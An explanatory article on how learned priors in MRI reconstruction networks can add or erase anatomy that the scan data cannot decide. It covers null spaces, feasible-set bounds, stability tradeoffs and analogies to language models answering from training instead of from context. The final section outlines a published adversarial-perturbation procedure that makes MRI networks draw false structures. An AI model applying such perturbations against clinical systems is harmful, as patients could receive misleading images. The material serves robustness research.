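# Learned priors that override evidence in medical image reconstruction and language models

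## Why reconstructing an image requires a prior

Image reconstruction is the computation that turns a scanner's raw measurements into a picture of the inside of the body. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the raw measurements look nothing like anatomy, and collecting a full set is slow. Researchers and hospitals shorten scans by collecting fewer measurements and using software to compute the image. But many different images fit a smaller set of measurements. To choose one, the software needs a prior, which is an expectation about what bodies look like that is fixed before the scan begins. Since about 2016, researchers have increasingly obtained priors by training neural networks on other people's scans, and a network trained this way can add structures to the image that the patient does not have.

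Something similar may happen in a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, when it answers from its training instead of from the document supplied with the question. How far the similarity goes is an open question. The imaging case comes first because its mathematics is much clearer.

### What an MRI scanner measures

An MRI scanner holds the body in a strong magnetic field and sends in a radio pulse. Hydrogen nuclei, mostly those in water, then give off a faint radio signal. Additional magnetic fields, called gradients, make the frequency of that signal depend on position. Lustig, Donoho and colleagues, in *Compressed Sensing MRI*, compare this to a piano. Each place in the body is like a key with its own pitch, and the receiver picks up all the notes at once, as a chord. A listener with a good enough ear can tell which keys were pressed and how hard.

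Each MRI measurement gives the strength of one spatial frequency, a pattern of light and dark stripes across the entire image, rather than the brightness of a single spot in the body. Broad stripes carry the overall contrast, and narrow stripes carry edges and fine detail. The measurements are stored in a grid called k-space, with the broad stripes at the centre and the narrow ones towards the outside. Once the grid is full, the inverse Fourier transform adds up the stripes in the right proportions to produce the image.

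The scanner fills the grid line by line. In the basic scheme, each line takes one repetition of the pulse sequence, so scan time is the repetition time multiplied by the number of lines, as *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance physics for clinicians* explains. With 320 lines and a repetition time of 2.5 seconds, a scan takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. Many sequences collect several lines per repetition, but collecting a quarter of the lines still takes a quarter of the time. An examination usually includes several such scans and can easily take more than 30 minutes, as Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues note in *fastMRI* (2018). The acceleration factor is the usual measure of the time saved. A factor of 4 means sampling 25% of the lines, as Noordman, Yakar and colleagues define it in *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction* (2023).

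The effect of leaving out lines depends on which ones are missing. In *k-Space tutorial*, Moratal, Vallés-Luch and colleagues (2008) simulated the options on a heart scan. Keeping only the central 30% of the lines removed many of the edges in the image, though they add that keeping 80% usually makes little visible difference. Skipping every second line caused aliasing, in which the image folds over on itself and tissue from one place appears on top of tissue from another. The masks in fastMRI, a large public dataset of raw knee and brain scans, compromise by keeping a solid block of lines at the centre (8% of all lines at fourfold acceleration, 4% at eightfold) and spreading the other sampled lines over the rest of the grid.

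### A scanner with two pixels

All of this fits into one short equation:

$$y = Ax + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values in the true image, $y$ is the list of measurements, and $A$ is the forward model, the known rule that gives the measurements an object would produce. Recovering $x$ from $y$ is the inverse problem. According to *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), the forward model is known precisely in many kinds of imaging, though patient movement or an uneven magnetic field can make it wrong.

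A simple example of the difficulty is an object with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a scanner that measures only their sum. If the true object is (7, 3) and the noise is negligible, the reading is 10. But (5, 5), (8, 2) and every other pair that adds up to 10 would give the same reading. The reading rules out pairs such as (4, 4), but it doesn't determine how the ten units are divided between the pixels.

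A change to the image leaves the reading the same only if it adds some amount $t$ to one pixel and subtracts $t$ from the other. These changes, $(t, -t)$, make up the scanner's null space. A reconstruction is consistent if putting it through the forward model reproduces the measurements to within the noise. For a reading of 10, (8, 2) and (3, 7) are both consistent, and (4, 4) is not. If the noise can reach 0.5, any pair with a sum between 9.5 and 10.5 is consistent. Checking consistency takes little computation and requires no knowledge of the true object, which makes it attractive as a safeguard. But it cannot catch an error in the null space, so (3, 7) passes even though it swaps the patient's two pixels.

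Every object is the sum of a part that the scanner measures and a part in the null space. In the example, (7, 3) = (5, 5) + (2, −2). The data determine (5, 5), but (2, −2) has to come from a source other than the data.

The two-pixel toy example is a small case of accelerated MRI. An image of two pixels has exactly two spatial frequencies, the sum and the difference, so a scanner that records only the sum is an MRI scanner running at an acceleration factor of 2. An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 unknowns. With a single receiver coil and fourfold acceleration, there are 25,600 measurements, which leaves 76,800 independent ways to alter the image without altering the data. These alterations make up the null space, which *The troublesome kernel* (2020) notes is always present when there are fewer measurements than unknowns.

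Most clinical scanners have several coils, which helps. The knee scans in fastMRI came from an array of 15, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. Suppose the toy scanner has a second coil that picks up the right-hand pixel at 90% strength. It reads 7 + 2.7 = 9.7, which is 0.3 less than the first coil's reading. That difference is 10% of the right-hand pixel, so the pixel is 3. But if the second reading is too low by just 0.1, the answer becomes (6, 4). Real coils amplify noise in the same way, which is one reason why 15 coils do not make scans 15 times faster. Routine protocols speed up scans by factors of about 2 to 4, according to *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025). In practice, then, some changes to the image do affect the data, but too faintly to be recovered reliably. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar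 and colleagues, 2021) defines a "generalized" null space that includes these changes.

### Hand-made and learned priors

Classical methods choose among the consistent images by writing a preference down as a formula. They look for the image that minimises

$$\|y - Ax\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The first term is the misfit to the measurements. The second, $R(x)$, is a penalty that is large for undesirable images, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

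One common preference is for smoothness. If the penalty is the squared difference between the two pixels, a reading of 10 gives (5, 5). Another preference is for sparsity, which assumes that a few non-zero numbers can describe the image. If the penalty is the number of non-zero pixels, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good answers. The true object was (7, 3), so the smoothness penalty erased a real difference and the sparsity penalty exaggerated or reversed it.

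Sparsity works far better on real scans because it is applied to the coefficients of a compressed description of the image, not to raw pixels. Lustig and colleagues show a brain image in which the largest 10% of these coefficients hold the important information. How well sparsity works also depends on how the scanner skips lines. Evenly spaced gaps produce shifted copies of the signal that are all equally likely, which is the same tie as between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Random gaps produce something closer to noise, which an algorithm can remove step by step.

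Zbontar and colleagues tested how much weight, $\lambda$, to give a prior that penalises brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, using knee scans with a single simulated coil. At fourfold acceleration, a weight of 0.01 worked best in most cases. At eightfold acceleration, which leaves half as much data, 0.1 was slightly better. The eightfold results were still worse. On scans without fat suppression, the lowest normalised squared error rose from 0.029 at fourfold to 0.054 at eightfold. Heavier weights also gave smoother images that lacked the fine texture of the full scan.

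A learned prior comes from examples instead of a formula. Most commonly, researchers take many fully sampled scans, delete lines from them in software, and train a neural network to produce the full image from what is left. Suppose that in every training patient the left pixel is four times as bright as the right. The trained network will reconstruct a reading of 10 as (8, 2). This is closer to the patient at (7, 3) than either hand-made prior came, but for a patient at (3, 7) it is much worse than (5, 5), and the image still looks like an ordinary patient's.

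Çukur and colleagues write that hand-made priors tend to lose features by over-smoothing the image and weakening fine structure. They say networks trained on a population risk "leakage", where features common among the training subjects appear in the image of a patient who lacks them. Unlike blurring, leaked anatomy may give a radiologist no warning that something is wrong.

Many designers keep the forward model inside the network as a partial remedy. These networks alternate between a learned step, which cleans up the image, and a data-consistency step, which pulls it back towards the measurements. *Coarse-to-Fine 3D MRI Reconstruction via Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) still uses this design, combining a prior learned from data with consistency updates. Noordman and colleagues report that networks with such steps substantially outperform networks without them, but that the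 benefit shrinks as acceleration rises, because less of k-space is measured. In the toy, the consistency step would move an output of (8, 3) to (7.5, 2.5), but it would leave (8, 2) unchanged because that output already fits the measurement, whether or not it matches the patient's true values.

### What Bayes' rule adds

Bayes' rule covers both kinds of prior. In words: the probability of an image after the scan is proportional to how well that image accounts for the measurements, multiplied by how probable the image was before the scan. As a formula:

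$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(y)}$$

The prior is $p(x)$, the result $p(x \mid y)$ is the posterior, and dividing by $p(y)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two terms, which are the misfit and the penalty of the earlier formula when the noise follows a bell curve. A hand-made penalty is therefore a prior written in another form. Nobody writes down $p(x)$ for a network trained end to end. According to Bhadra and colleagues, the training images and the layout of the network specify it implicitly, so we cannot inspect it directly.

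Now compare two images, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only by something in the null space. Both account for the measurements equally well, so that factor cancels:

$$\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x' \mid y)} = \frac{p(x)}{p(x')}$$

If (8, 2) was nine times as common as (2, 8) before the scan, it is still nine times as probable after a reading of 10. The scan rules out (4, 4), but even a correct Bayesian calculation leaves the odds of which side is brighter unchanged.

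This is why better software alone cannot remove the problem. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, argue that false detail can arise from the inverse problem itself and need not be a fault of one particular model. How much false detail is possible depends on how many images are both realistic and consistent with the data, a collection they call the feasible set. *MPFlow* (2026), which presents a generative reconstruction method, makes the related point that when the data are very incomplete, the posterior can assign some probability to images that are anatomically plausible but wrong.

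### Parametric knowledge and context

The same terms can describe a language model, but only by analogy, and experiments have to show how much of the analogy holds. The prior corresponds to the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its training alone, with no document or image supplied. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, locates this knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The evidence corresponds to the context, meaning the documents, images or other material supplied with the question. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a minimal example of a conflict between the two, in which a passage states that the capital of France is London and a question about France follows.

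For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a context $c$, Bayes' rule would read

$$P(a \mid q, c) \propto P(c \mid q, a)\, P(a \mid q)$$

Suppose a model is asked about a patient's left knee, but the report in its context covers only the right. If the report is about equally probable whatever the state of the left knee, the first factor is about the same for every answer and doesn't help choose between them. The model's answer then comes from its training, much as (8, 2) came from the training patients. That answer could be wrong without contradicting anything in the report, just as an image can be wrong but consistent with the measurements.

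The analogy between scanners and language models is inexact. Physics gives $p(y \mid x)$ for a scanner, but nobody has a formula for how probable a given passage is if a given answer is true, so a language model has no exact null space and no exact consistency check. There is also no guarantee that a model combines its prior with the evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, uses the terms "parametric prior" and "contextual posterior" but calls the framework a conceptual scaffold, not a measurement.

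The evidence also differs in kind. Scanner noise is usually small and its spread is known, but a retrieved page can be false. In May 2024 a search engine advised its users to add glue to pizza sauce. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) traces the advice to a joke in a forum thread, which the answer had followed faithfully. More weight on the prior, here the model's parametric knowledge, would have helped. The paper's own Bayesian treatment uses "prior" differently, to mean how often the context is right in a given setting.

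Researchers have not settled whether language models tend to rely too much on their training or on the context they are given. Augenstein writes that they often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training. Pham Van and Tran found the opposite in the two models they tested, which seldom gave the right answer after reading a wrong context, even on questions they answered correctly without one. The balance probably depends on the model, the question and the wording of the context, so an evaluator has to measure it case by case.

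Researchers in both fields call the resulting errors hallucinations. In imaging, the word was already in use in work on sharpening low-resolution pictures, where it meant fine detail in the output that the input did not contain. Its exact meaning in reconstruction is still disputed, but it broadly refers to realistic structure that the reconstruction adds or removes, contrary to the true object. "Confabulation" is the better word for language models, because using "hallucination" for both would suggest that the two errors share a mechanism, which is the question at issue. Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that patients report in good faith, so it fits a plausible false statement given as fact, without implying intent to deceive. A false statement alone does not show whether the model was also dishonest, meaning that it stated something other than what it believes.

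## Finding what the data cannot decide

A false structure can come from a gap in the data as well as from a poor network, so an evaluation should first establish how much two realistic bodies can differ and still produce the same scanner measurements. If they can differ only slightly, the method caused any badly wrong image. If one can have a cyst that the other lacks, replacing the method will not help, because the measurements don't show whether the cyst is there.

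Evaluators seem not to inspect the null space. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 263 studies and found none that did. A common check was whether the reconstruction was consistent with the measurements, which misses errors in the null space. The review categorized studies from their titles, abstracts and index terms, so it may have missed a few exceptions.

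### The feasible set and its diameter

The calculation needs the forward model $A$, a bound $\varepsilon$ on the noise, and a collection $\mathcal{M}$ of objects that count as realistic. The feasible set of a measurement $y$ is then

$$F_y = \{x \in \mathcal{M} : \|y - Ax\| < \varepsilon\}$$

The set $F_y$ contains every realistic object that could have produced the measurement $y$. Its diameter, $\operatorname{diam}(F_y)$, is the distance between the two members furthest apart, and it describes a single scan. The worst-case kernel size ("kernel" is another name for the null space) is the largest diameter that any measurement can give, so it describes the scanner and the patient population together.

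If the two-pixel scanner reads 10 with negligible noise, and pixels cannot be negative, the feasible set is the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Its diameter is $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$, or about 14.1. A reading of 2 gives a diameter of about 2.8. If no pixel can be brighter than 10, a reading of 18 also gives 2.8, because both pixels must be at least 8. Under both limits, a reading of 10 gives the largest possible diameter, so the kernel size is 14.1.

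These numbers depend heavily on what counts as realistic. If every patient's left pixel were four times as bright as the right, (8, 2) would be the only feasible object and the diameter would be zero. They also depend on how the evaluator measures distance. A small lesion may have little effect on a distance computed over the whole image, so Iagaru and colleagues sum the differences only within a region of interest.

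### Why half the diameter is unavoidable

Let $x$ and $x'$ be two feasible objects a distance $D$ apart. Both could have produced the reading $y$, and the reconstruction method receives only $y$, so it returns the same answer $z$ whichever of them is the patient. By the triangle inequality,

$$D = \|x - x'\| \le \|x - z\| + \|z - x'\|$$

Two numbers that add up to at least $D$ cannot both be smaller than $D/2$. The answer is therefore wrong by at least $D/2$ for one of the two patients. This argument does not depend on how the method computes $z$, so it applies to hand-made priors, neural networks and any future method.

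For a reading of 10, the unavoidable error is about 7.1. The answer (5, 5) achieves this because it is 7.1 from each end of the segment. Every other answer has a larger error for some possible patient. For example, (8, 2) is only 2.8 from (10, 0) but 11.3 from (0, 10).

*On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) proves the bound for a very general class of problems, including nonlinear forward models and methods that return several answers. The idea is older, and mathematicians who study numerical algorithms call the same quantity the diameter of information, as in *Homogeneous algorithms and solvable problems on cones* (2023). Any member of the feasible set is at most $D$ from the truth, because the truth is also in the set. An evaluator who finds one feasible object therefore has an answer whose worst error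 is at most twice the best achievable. *Data Assimilation and Sampling in Banach spaces* (2016) uses this fact to build near-optimal methods.

The worst-case error is always at least half the diameter, and sometimes even the best answer has a larger one. When three non-negative pixels sum to 10, the extreme objects are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Each is 14.1 from the others, so half the diameter is 7.1, but the best answer, 3.33 in every pixel, is 8.2 from all three. Jung's theorem, restated in *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (2026), limits how far the best worst-case error can exceed half the diameter. For straight-line distance in $d$ dimensions, that error is at most $D\sqrt{d/(2(d+1))}$, which is never more than about 71% of the diameter $D$. Gottschling and colleagues equate the best error with half the diameter in one example, which is correct for the two-pixel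 segment but not for this triangle.

The best compromise may also not resemble any real patient. Suppose every patient is either (7, 3) or (3, 7). These points are 5.7 apart, so the midpoint, (5, 5), is off by 2.8 in either case. A method that must return a realistic image has to pick one of the two and risks an error of 5.7, so requiring realism doubles the worst-case error. In a real scan, the compromise would probably look blurred, and a sharper image could be further from the truth.

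A worst case may also be rare. In *Average Kernel Sizes*, Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025) replace the largest distance with an average over pairs of objects that share a measurement. No method's average error can be lower than half of this average kernel size, which an engineer can compute before training anything. For linear scanners, a quick way to find such a pair is to reverse the sign of an image's null-space part. The image (7, 3) is (5, 5) plus a null-space part of (2, −2), so its reflection is (5, 5) − (2, −2), or (3, 7). If the reflection is also realistic, no method can have an average error below 2.8 over the two images.

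The same paper tests the average bound on a microscopy problem, locating a glowing molecule from a coarse, noisy image. For one microscope set-up, the lower bound on the error was 1.86 nanometres. The mean of the feasible positions had an error of 2.63, and a standard maximum-likelihood estimate had an error of 3.72. No method can close the gap between 1.86 and 2.63, because the mean is the best possible answer when errors are squared before averaging. The gap arises because the typical distance between two random members of a large set is about $\sqrt{2}$ times their typical distance from the mean. The test used 1,501 feasible positions for each measurement, so the bound was too low by a factor of about 1.41 in all four set-ups. With only two feasible objects, such as (7, 3) and (3, 7), the bound is exact.

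### What a consistent method can invent

Iagaru and colleagues use these quantities to define hallucination, which they call detail transfer. Let $x$ be the true object and $x_{det}$ a false detail. A method transfers a detail of size $\eta$ onto $x$, for some chosen set of noise values, if three conditions hold:

- The object with the detail, $x + x_{det}$, is itself realistic.
- For every noise value in the set, the output is within $\eta$ of $x + x_{det}$ and at least $\eta$ away from $x$.
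- For at least one of those noise values, the method outputs $x + x_{det}$ exactly.

If a network returns (8, 2) for a patient whose true values are (3, 7), the false detail is the difference, (5, −5). Its length is about 7.1, and the definition holds for every size up to that. A detail can also be something missing, such as a vessel.

If the method is consistent, the false detail must be nearly invisible in the measurements. The true object's noiseless measurement lies within $\varepsilon$ of the reading, because that is the bound on the noise. The output's measurement also lies within $\varepsilon$ of the reading, because the method is consistent. The two are therefore less than $2\varepsilon$ apart:

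$$\|A(x + x_{det}) - Ax\| \le \|A(x + x_{det}) - y\| + \|y - Ax\| < 2\varepsilon$$

Suppose the noise on the two-pixel scanner stays below 0.5. The patient's true image is (7, 3), the scanner reads 10.4 and the network returns (8, 2.8). That image sums to 10.8, which is within 0.5 of the reading, so it passes the consistency check. The false detail is (1, −0.2), which changes the sum by 0.8. In any image that passes the check, false detail changes the sum by less than 1. This limits only the effect on the measurement. The false detail itself can be as large as the diameter of the feasible set, and a false detail of (5, −5) does not change the sum at all.

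Consistency alone cannot prevent detail transfer. If a method returns one realistic, consistent image, some feasible object lies at least half the diameter of the feasible set away from it. If that object is the patient, the difference between the two is a false detail. Iagaru and colleagues prove this for false details of any size below half the diameter, and extend the result to methods that return several images close together. They prove a similar result for methods whose output barely changes with noise. The only remedies are to collect better measurements, reduce the noise or show that some feasible objects never occur.

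The argument also lets an evaluator predict an error without scanning the patient or having the true image. If a network reconstructs (8, 2) perfectly from a reading of 10, and (3, 7) is realistic for a patient and gives the same reading, the network must get (3, 7) wrong.

### Searching a dataset for feasible pairs

Iagaru and colleagues propose a search that estimates the diameter for a given measurement without using a reconstruction method. Software applies the forward model to every image in a dataset and keeps the images whose simulated measurements fall within the noise bound of the real one. It then returns the two of these that are furthest apart. Half the distance between them is an error that no method can rule out. A person should also look at the pair, because the distance does not show whether the images differ in overall brightness or in anatomy. If the software keeps no images,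 the search is inconclusive.

The estimate never exceeds the true diameter, and it approaches that value as the dataset grows, provided the sampling eventually covers every kind of realistic object. A large estimate therefore shows that the data are ambiguous, but a small one does not rule out ambiguity, because the dataset may lack a patient who would reveal it.

The clearest demonstration used handwritten digits. Iagaru and colleagues shrank images of 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained the same network to restore them at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. With no noise, no two digits shared a measurement and the kernel size was zero. The most similar small images were between 0.2 and 0.4 apart, so even noise of 0.3 was enough to make some of them indistinguishable. The researchers inspected the first 100 test images by eye and found no hallucinations without noise, some at 0.3, and more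 frequent and more serious ones at 0.6.

The training data contained no 1s, 3s or 4s, which makes the network's errors harder to interpret. At a noise level of 0.6, for example, the network turned a 4 into a 9, a digit it had seen in training. But the network trained without noise restored the missing digits accurately, so their absence alone cannot explain the errors. Noise made the measurements ambiguous, and the gap in the training data may then have influenced which digit the network produced.

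The digits also show a weakness in the definition, which even a correct reconstruction can meet. The 4 that became a 9 met it for differences of 0.70 to 0.90 per pixel, but a 7 that the network restored correctly also met it, for differences of 0.17 to 0.37. Someone has to decide how large a difference must be before it counts as a hallucination, and in medicine that requires clinical judgement.

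For satellite images, the task was to sharpen pictures from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. The dataset had only 179 image pairs, too few for two whole images to share a measurement, so the researchers cut the pictures into more than 160,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The search then found pairs of patches that could share a measurement. One alternative placed farmland in the middle of a forest, which is unlikely but fits the coarse picture. Because the search handles each patch separately, it ignores the surrounding area and probably overstates how ambiguous the full image is.

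They also compared the diameters with the errors of a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in steps. Its worst errors were often close to half the diameter. This suggests that the model's output lay near the middle of the feasible set, as (5, 5) does for the two-pixel scanner, and lost sharp detail as a result.

The search failed on MRI, in a test on more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI with a single simulated coil and eightfold acceleration. Since nobody knows the right noise bound, the researchers looked for the smallest bound at which two slices would share a measurement. Even the closest pairs were too different. A trained network (a U-Net, the standard baseline for fastMRI) recovered details from each slice that were missing from the other, so the difference between their measurements was not just noise. This is not surprising, because two people's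 brains differ in many ways, and some of those differences will show up in the measurements.

### Pasting a detail into a reconstruction

The alternative is to start from one image and change a single detail. This second procedure needs a known, linear forward model, and it addresses questions that a radiologist might ask, such as whether the reconstruction could have missed a cyst in a particular place. The steps are as follows:

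1. Check that the reconstruction is consistent with the measurements and looks realistic.
2. Take a detail from another image, move it to the region in question and subtract the reconstruction there. Set the difference to zero everywhere else.
3. Project the difference onto the null space, which removes everything the scanner would have measured.
4. Add what is left to the reconstruction and blend the edges.
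5. Look at the result.

In single-coil MRI, software computes the projection by taking the Fourier transform of the difference, setting the sampled k-space lines to zero and transforming back. Blending reintroduces a small measurable component, but the researchers report that it is usually comparable to the noise if the blending is done carefully.

On the two-pixel scanner, suppose the reconstruction is (8, 2) and the user wonders whether the right pixel could be 7. If the user pastes in values from a patient at (3, 7), the difference is (−5, 5). This lies entirely in the null space, so the result is (3, 7), and the data cannot exclude it. If the user instead pastes in values from a patient at (9, 7), the difference is (1, 5), and the projection keeps only (−2, 2). The result is (6, 4), so the right pixel rises by 2 instead of 5.

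The same interpretation applies to real images. If the edited image looks realistic and clearly shows the detail, the patient may have it, whatever the reconstruction shows. If the detail has faded or the image no longer looks like anatomy, the measurements contain enough information to determine whether the detail is present. Conversely, pasting plain tissue over a lesion tests whether the lesion might be false.

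Iagaru and colleagues edited fastMRI brain slices in this way, then ran the U-Net on simulated measurements of the original and edited versions. They added blood vessels to one slice, removed them from another, replaced a ventricle (a fluid-filled space near the centre of the brain), and added a pineal cyst (a fluid-filled sac in a small gland nearby). All four edited slices looked realistic to them. For each slice, the U-Net produced almost the same image from both versions, without the edit. If a real patient had had that cyst, the network would have erased it from the image.

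A mass gave a different result because much of it lay in the part of the image that the scanner measures, so the projection distorted it badly. The researchers conclude that no consistent method could have invented or missed the original mass. They were unsure whether the distorted version still looked realistic, but if it did, the U-Net missed that version too.

These results come from one simulated coil. Clinical scanners use several, which shrinks the null space, so fewer details would probably disappear at the same acceleration. The choice of details is also limited. The cyst and the mass came from fastMRI+, a set of expert labels for the fastMRI scans. According to Mai and colleagues, its thirty categories of brain pathology do not include haemorrhage or distinguish a fresh stroke from an old one. Evaluators using these labels therefore cannot test whether a method would erase the findings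 that matter most in an emergency.

To get numbers, Iagaru and colleagues automated the ventricle swap. The ventricle sits in nearly the same place in most people, so software could cut it out with a fixed rectangle. They made 2,000 pairs and kept 1,686, discarding those with measurements that were too different, inconsistent reconstructions, or reconstructions that differed too much from each other relative to the size of the detail. For each remaining pair, they compared the U-Net's larger error with half the distance between the two images. The error was usually larger than that, but of the same order of magnitude. Sometimes it exceeded the full distance, because the U-Net's output usually matched neither image.

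The triangle inequality guarantees the lower bound for any two images, so this experiment could not have refuted it. The experiment measured how close the network comes to the best possible compromise. The result of 1,686 out of 2,000 does not estimate how often the U-Net loses anatomy, because the filters had removed pairs that the U-Net could distinguish.

In the satellite images, the researchers could change buildings from good condition to poor without noticeably changing the coarse picture. When they tried to erase a group of houses, the projection only blurred them. A user could therefore trust that the houses were there, but not that the buildings were in good condition.

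### Automating the search for alternatives

Manual pasting tests only the details that someone thinks to try. An alternative is to run a generative model many times, but Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Detail* that such models rarely return unlikely images. A rare pathology could fit the data and still never appear among the samples.

Their own method starts from any reconstruction and searches for images that differ from it in meaning. It repeatedly adjusts the regions where a lesion detector flags a possible pathology, in the direction that most changes the detector's internal representation of them. After each adjustment, it restores the measured k-space values so that the image still fits the data. It also keeps each new image within a fixed distance of the original to limit false alarms. The search takes about three seconds per image.

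The researchers tested the method on knee scans with fastMRI+ labels, starting from three reconstruction methods. A separate detector found more of the labelled pathologies in sets of three images from the method than in three ordinary reconstructions, with similar or better precision. No radiologists took part, so the test shows a gain only for automated detection. An earlier method, *Segmentation-guided MRI reconstruction for meaningfully diverse reconstructions* (2024), searches for the images that give the largest and smallest outline of a structure. This expresses the ambiguity in anatomical terms, such as the range of volumes the data allow.

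Neither search is exhaustive, so both can miss feasible images, as the dataset search can. They also don't establish whether an alternative image that fits the measurements shows a body that could exist. Software can check the fit in a fraction of a second, but Iagaru and colleagues know of no realism check with general guarantees, and they leave that decision to a person looking at the image.

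## Choosing between accuracy and stability

Many details change a scanner's measurements only slightly, so noise can hide them or be mistaken for them. A reconstruction method can recover such a detail only by amplifying small differences in the data, which also amplifies noise. If the method does not amplify small differences, noise has little effect on the image, but patients who differ in that detail get nearly the same image.

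### Why accuracy requires amplification

Take two images, $x$ and $x'$, that are 10 apart but have noiseless measurements only 0.1 apart. Suppose a method $\Psi$ recovers each of them to within 1. By the triangle inequality,

$$10 \le \|x - \Psi(Ax)\| + \|\Psi(Ax) - \Psi(Ax')\| + \|\Psi(Ax') - x'\|$$

The first and last terms are at most 1 each, so the two outputs are at least 8 apart. Since their inputs are only 0.1 apart, the method amplifies the difference by a factor of at least 80. Noise of size 0.1 in the wrong direction would move the output by 8 or more.

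In general, if the images are $D$ apart, the errors are at most $r$ and the measurements are $d$ apart, then

$$\text{amplification} \ge \frac{D - 2r}{d}$$

In the example, perfect recovery would require an amplification of 100. A method with an error of 5 on both images would need no amplification, because it could return the midpoint between them for both. The formula gives the minimum amplification for any method, whether it uses a hand-designed penalty or a neural network. A poorly trained network can amplify much more than its accuracy requires.

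The two-pixel scanner shows the same effect when it has a second coil that picks up the right-hand pixel at 90% strength. The coils read 10 and 9.7 for a patient with pixel values (7, 3), and 10 and 9.3 for a patient with pixel values (3, 7). The images are 5.7 apart and the readings are 0.4 apart, so a method that recovers both images exactly has to amplify differences in the readings about 14 times. If noise lowers the first patient's second reading by 0.4, this method returns the second patient's image. Accepting an error of 1 in each image reduces the minimum amplification to about 9.

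### Kernel awareness and the main theorems

Gottschling, Antun, Hansen and Adcock develop this argument in *The troublesome kernel*, published in final form in *SIAM Review* in 2025. Their tradeoff theorem assumes that the same small number, $\eta$, bounds both the reconstruction errors and the difference between the measurements. The amplification is then at least $(\|x - x'\| - 2\eta)/\eta$, which grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches zero.

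A method has kernel awareness if it takes the null space into account and does not separate images that give nearly the same measurements. Ordinary training does not provide this, because it minimises the error on the training images. If two of those images look different but have nearly the same measurements, a small training error forces the network to be unstable. The theorem also covers a network that recovers one patient's image well and another patient's very similar image badly, because its outputs are again far apart for nearly equal inputs.

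This kind of instability also produces false details. If the noise equals $Ax' - Ax$, the noisy measurements of $x$ are identical to the noiseless measurements of $x'$, and the method returns something close to $x'$. The reconstruction can therefore show a lesion that is only in $x'$, which is a false positive, or miss one that is only in $x$.

A stable method can make the same mistake even without noise. Suppose the method amplifies any change in the data by at most a factor of $L$, it recovers an image with a certain detail to within $\delta$, and the detail changes the measurements by at most $\delta$. A scan of a patient who lacks the detail, with noise of at most $\delta$, gives measurements within $2\delta$ of those for the image with the detail, so the two outputs differ by at most $2L\delta$. Adding the original recovery error puts the patient's output within $(1 + 2L)\delta$ of an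 image showing a detail the patient does not have. A smaller $L$ makes this bound tighter.

To demonstrate this, the researchers added two artificial details, a cartoon mouse and a thumb, to a brain image and trained a network to recover the image from 20% of k-space. The mouse lay in the null space, while the thumb had a large effect on the measurements. When they removed both details from the image, the network still drew the mouse but not the thumb. They had trained the network to recover this specific image, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

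Good test results do not rule out invented details in other images. *The troublesome kernel* also proves that if a method has small errors on a finite set of images, there are infinitely many larger populations containing that set on which the method invents a detail in every other image. The finite set can include the test images as well as the training images, so the theorem is not about ordinary overfitting. Its practical force is limited because the proof constructs these populations to defeat the method, and real patients may not form such a population. The theorem also shows that an algorithm with full knowledge of the population can avoid these errors.

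A network that fits its training data perfectly may not be the best method. With only the first coil, patients at (7, 3) and (3, 7) give the same reading, and estimating the midpoint, (5, 5), gives the smallest worst-case error. But no training example pairs that reading with (5, 5), so a network that reproduces its training examples will not return it.

### Searching for harmful perturbations

Tests for instability in image reconstruction predate this theory. Huang and colleagues searched for harmful perturbations in limited-angle CT in 2018, and Antun, Renna and colleagues published a broader set of tests in 2020. In one test, they searched for a small change to the input that would cause a large change in the output. In another, they added a small detail absent from the training images to see whether the network would reproduce it. In a third, they changed the number of measurements and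 found that extra data did not necessarily improve a network's images, although it normally improves those of classical methods.

The search works because software can calculate how each input value affects a neural network's output. The software changes the data slightly in the most harmful direction, recalculates and repeats, keeping the total change below a set limit.

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, used this approach to add a chosen structure to the image. They tested two networks trained on fastMRI: the U-Net and the end-to-end variational network (E2E-VarNet), which alternates learned steps with data-consistency steps. For each scan they proceeded as follows:

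1. Reconstruct the unaltered data and draw a short white line in the centre of the result. This is the target image.
2. Start from a random change to the data, with no entry altered by more than one millionth in the data's own units.
3. Adjust the change to bring the output closer to the target inside the marked region, and closer to the original reconstruction everywhere else.
4. Repeat the adjustment 150 times and keep the best result.

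The original and altered data produced almost identical images when the researchers used a simple inverse Fourier transform. The average SSIM (a similarity score on which identical images get 1) between these images rounded to 1.00 in every test. The networks' reconstructions differed more. For the U-Net, the average SSIM was 0.95 on single-coil knee scans, 0.82 on multi-coil knee scans and 0.68 on multi-coil brain scans. For the E2E-VarNet, it was 0.93 on multi-coil knee scans and 0.98 on multi-coil brain scans. The damage often spread well beyond the line and sometimes changed the shape of the knee joint or resembled brain folds that did not exist.

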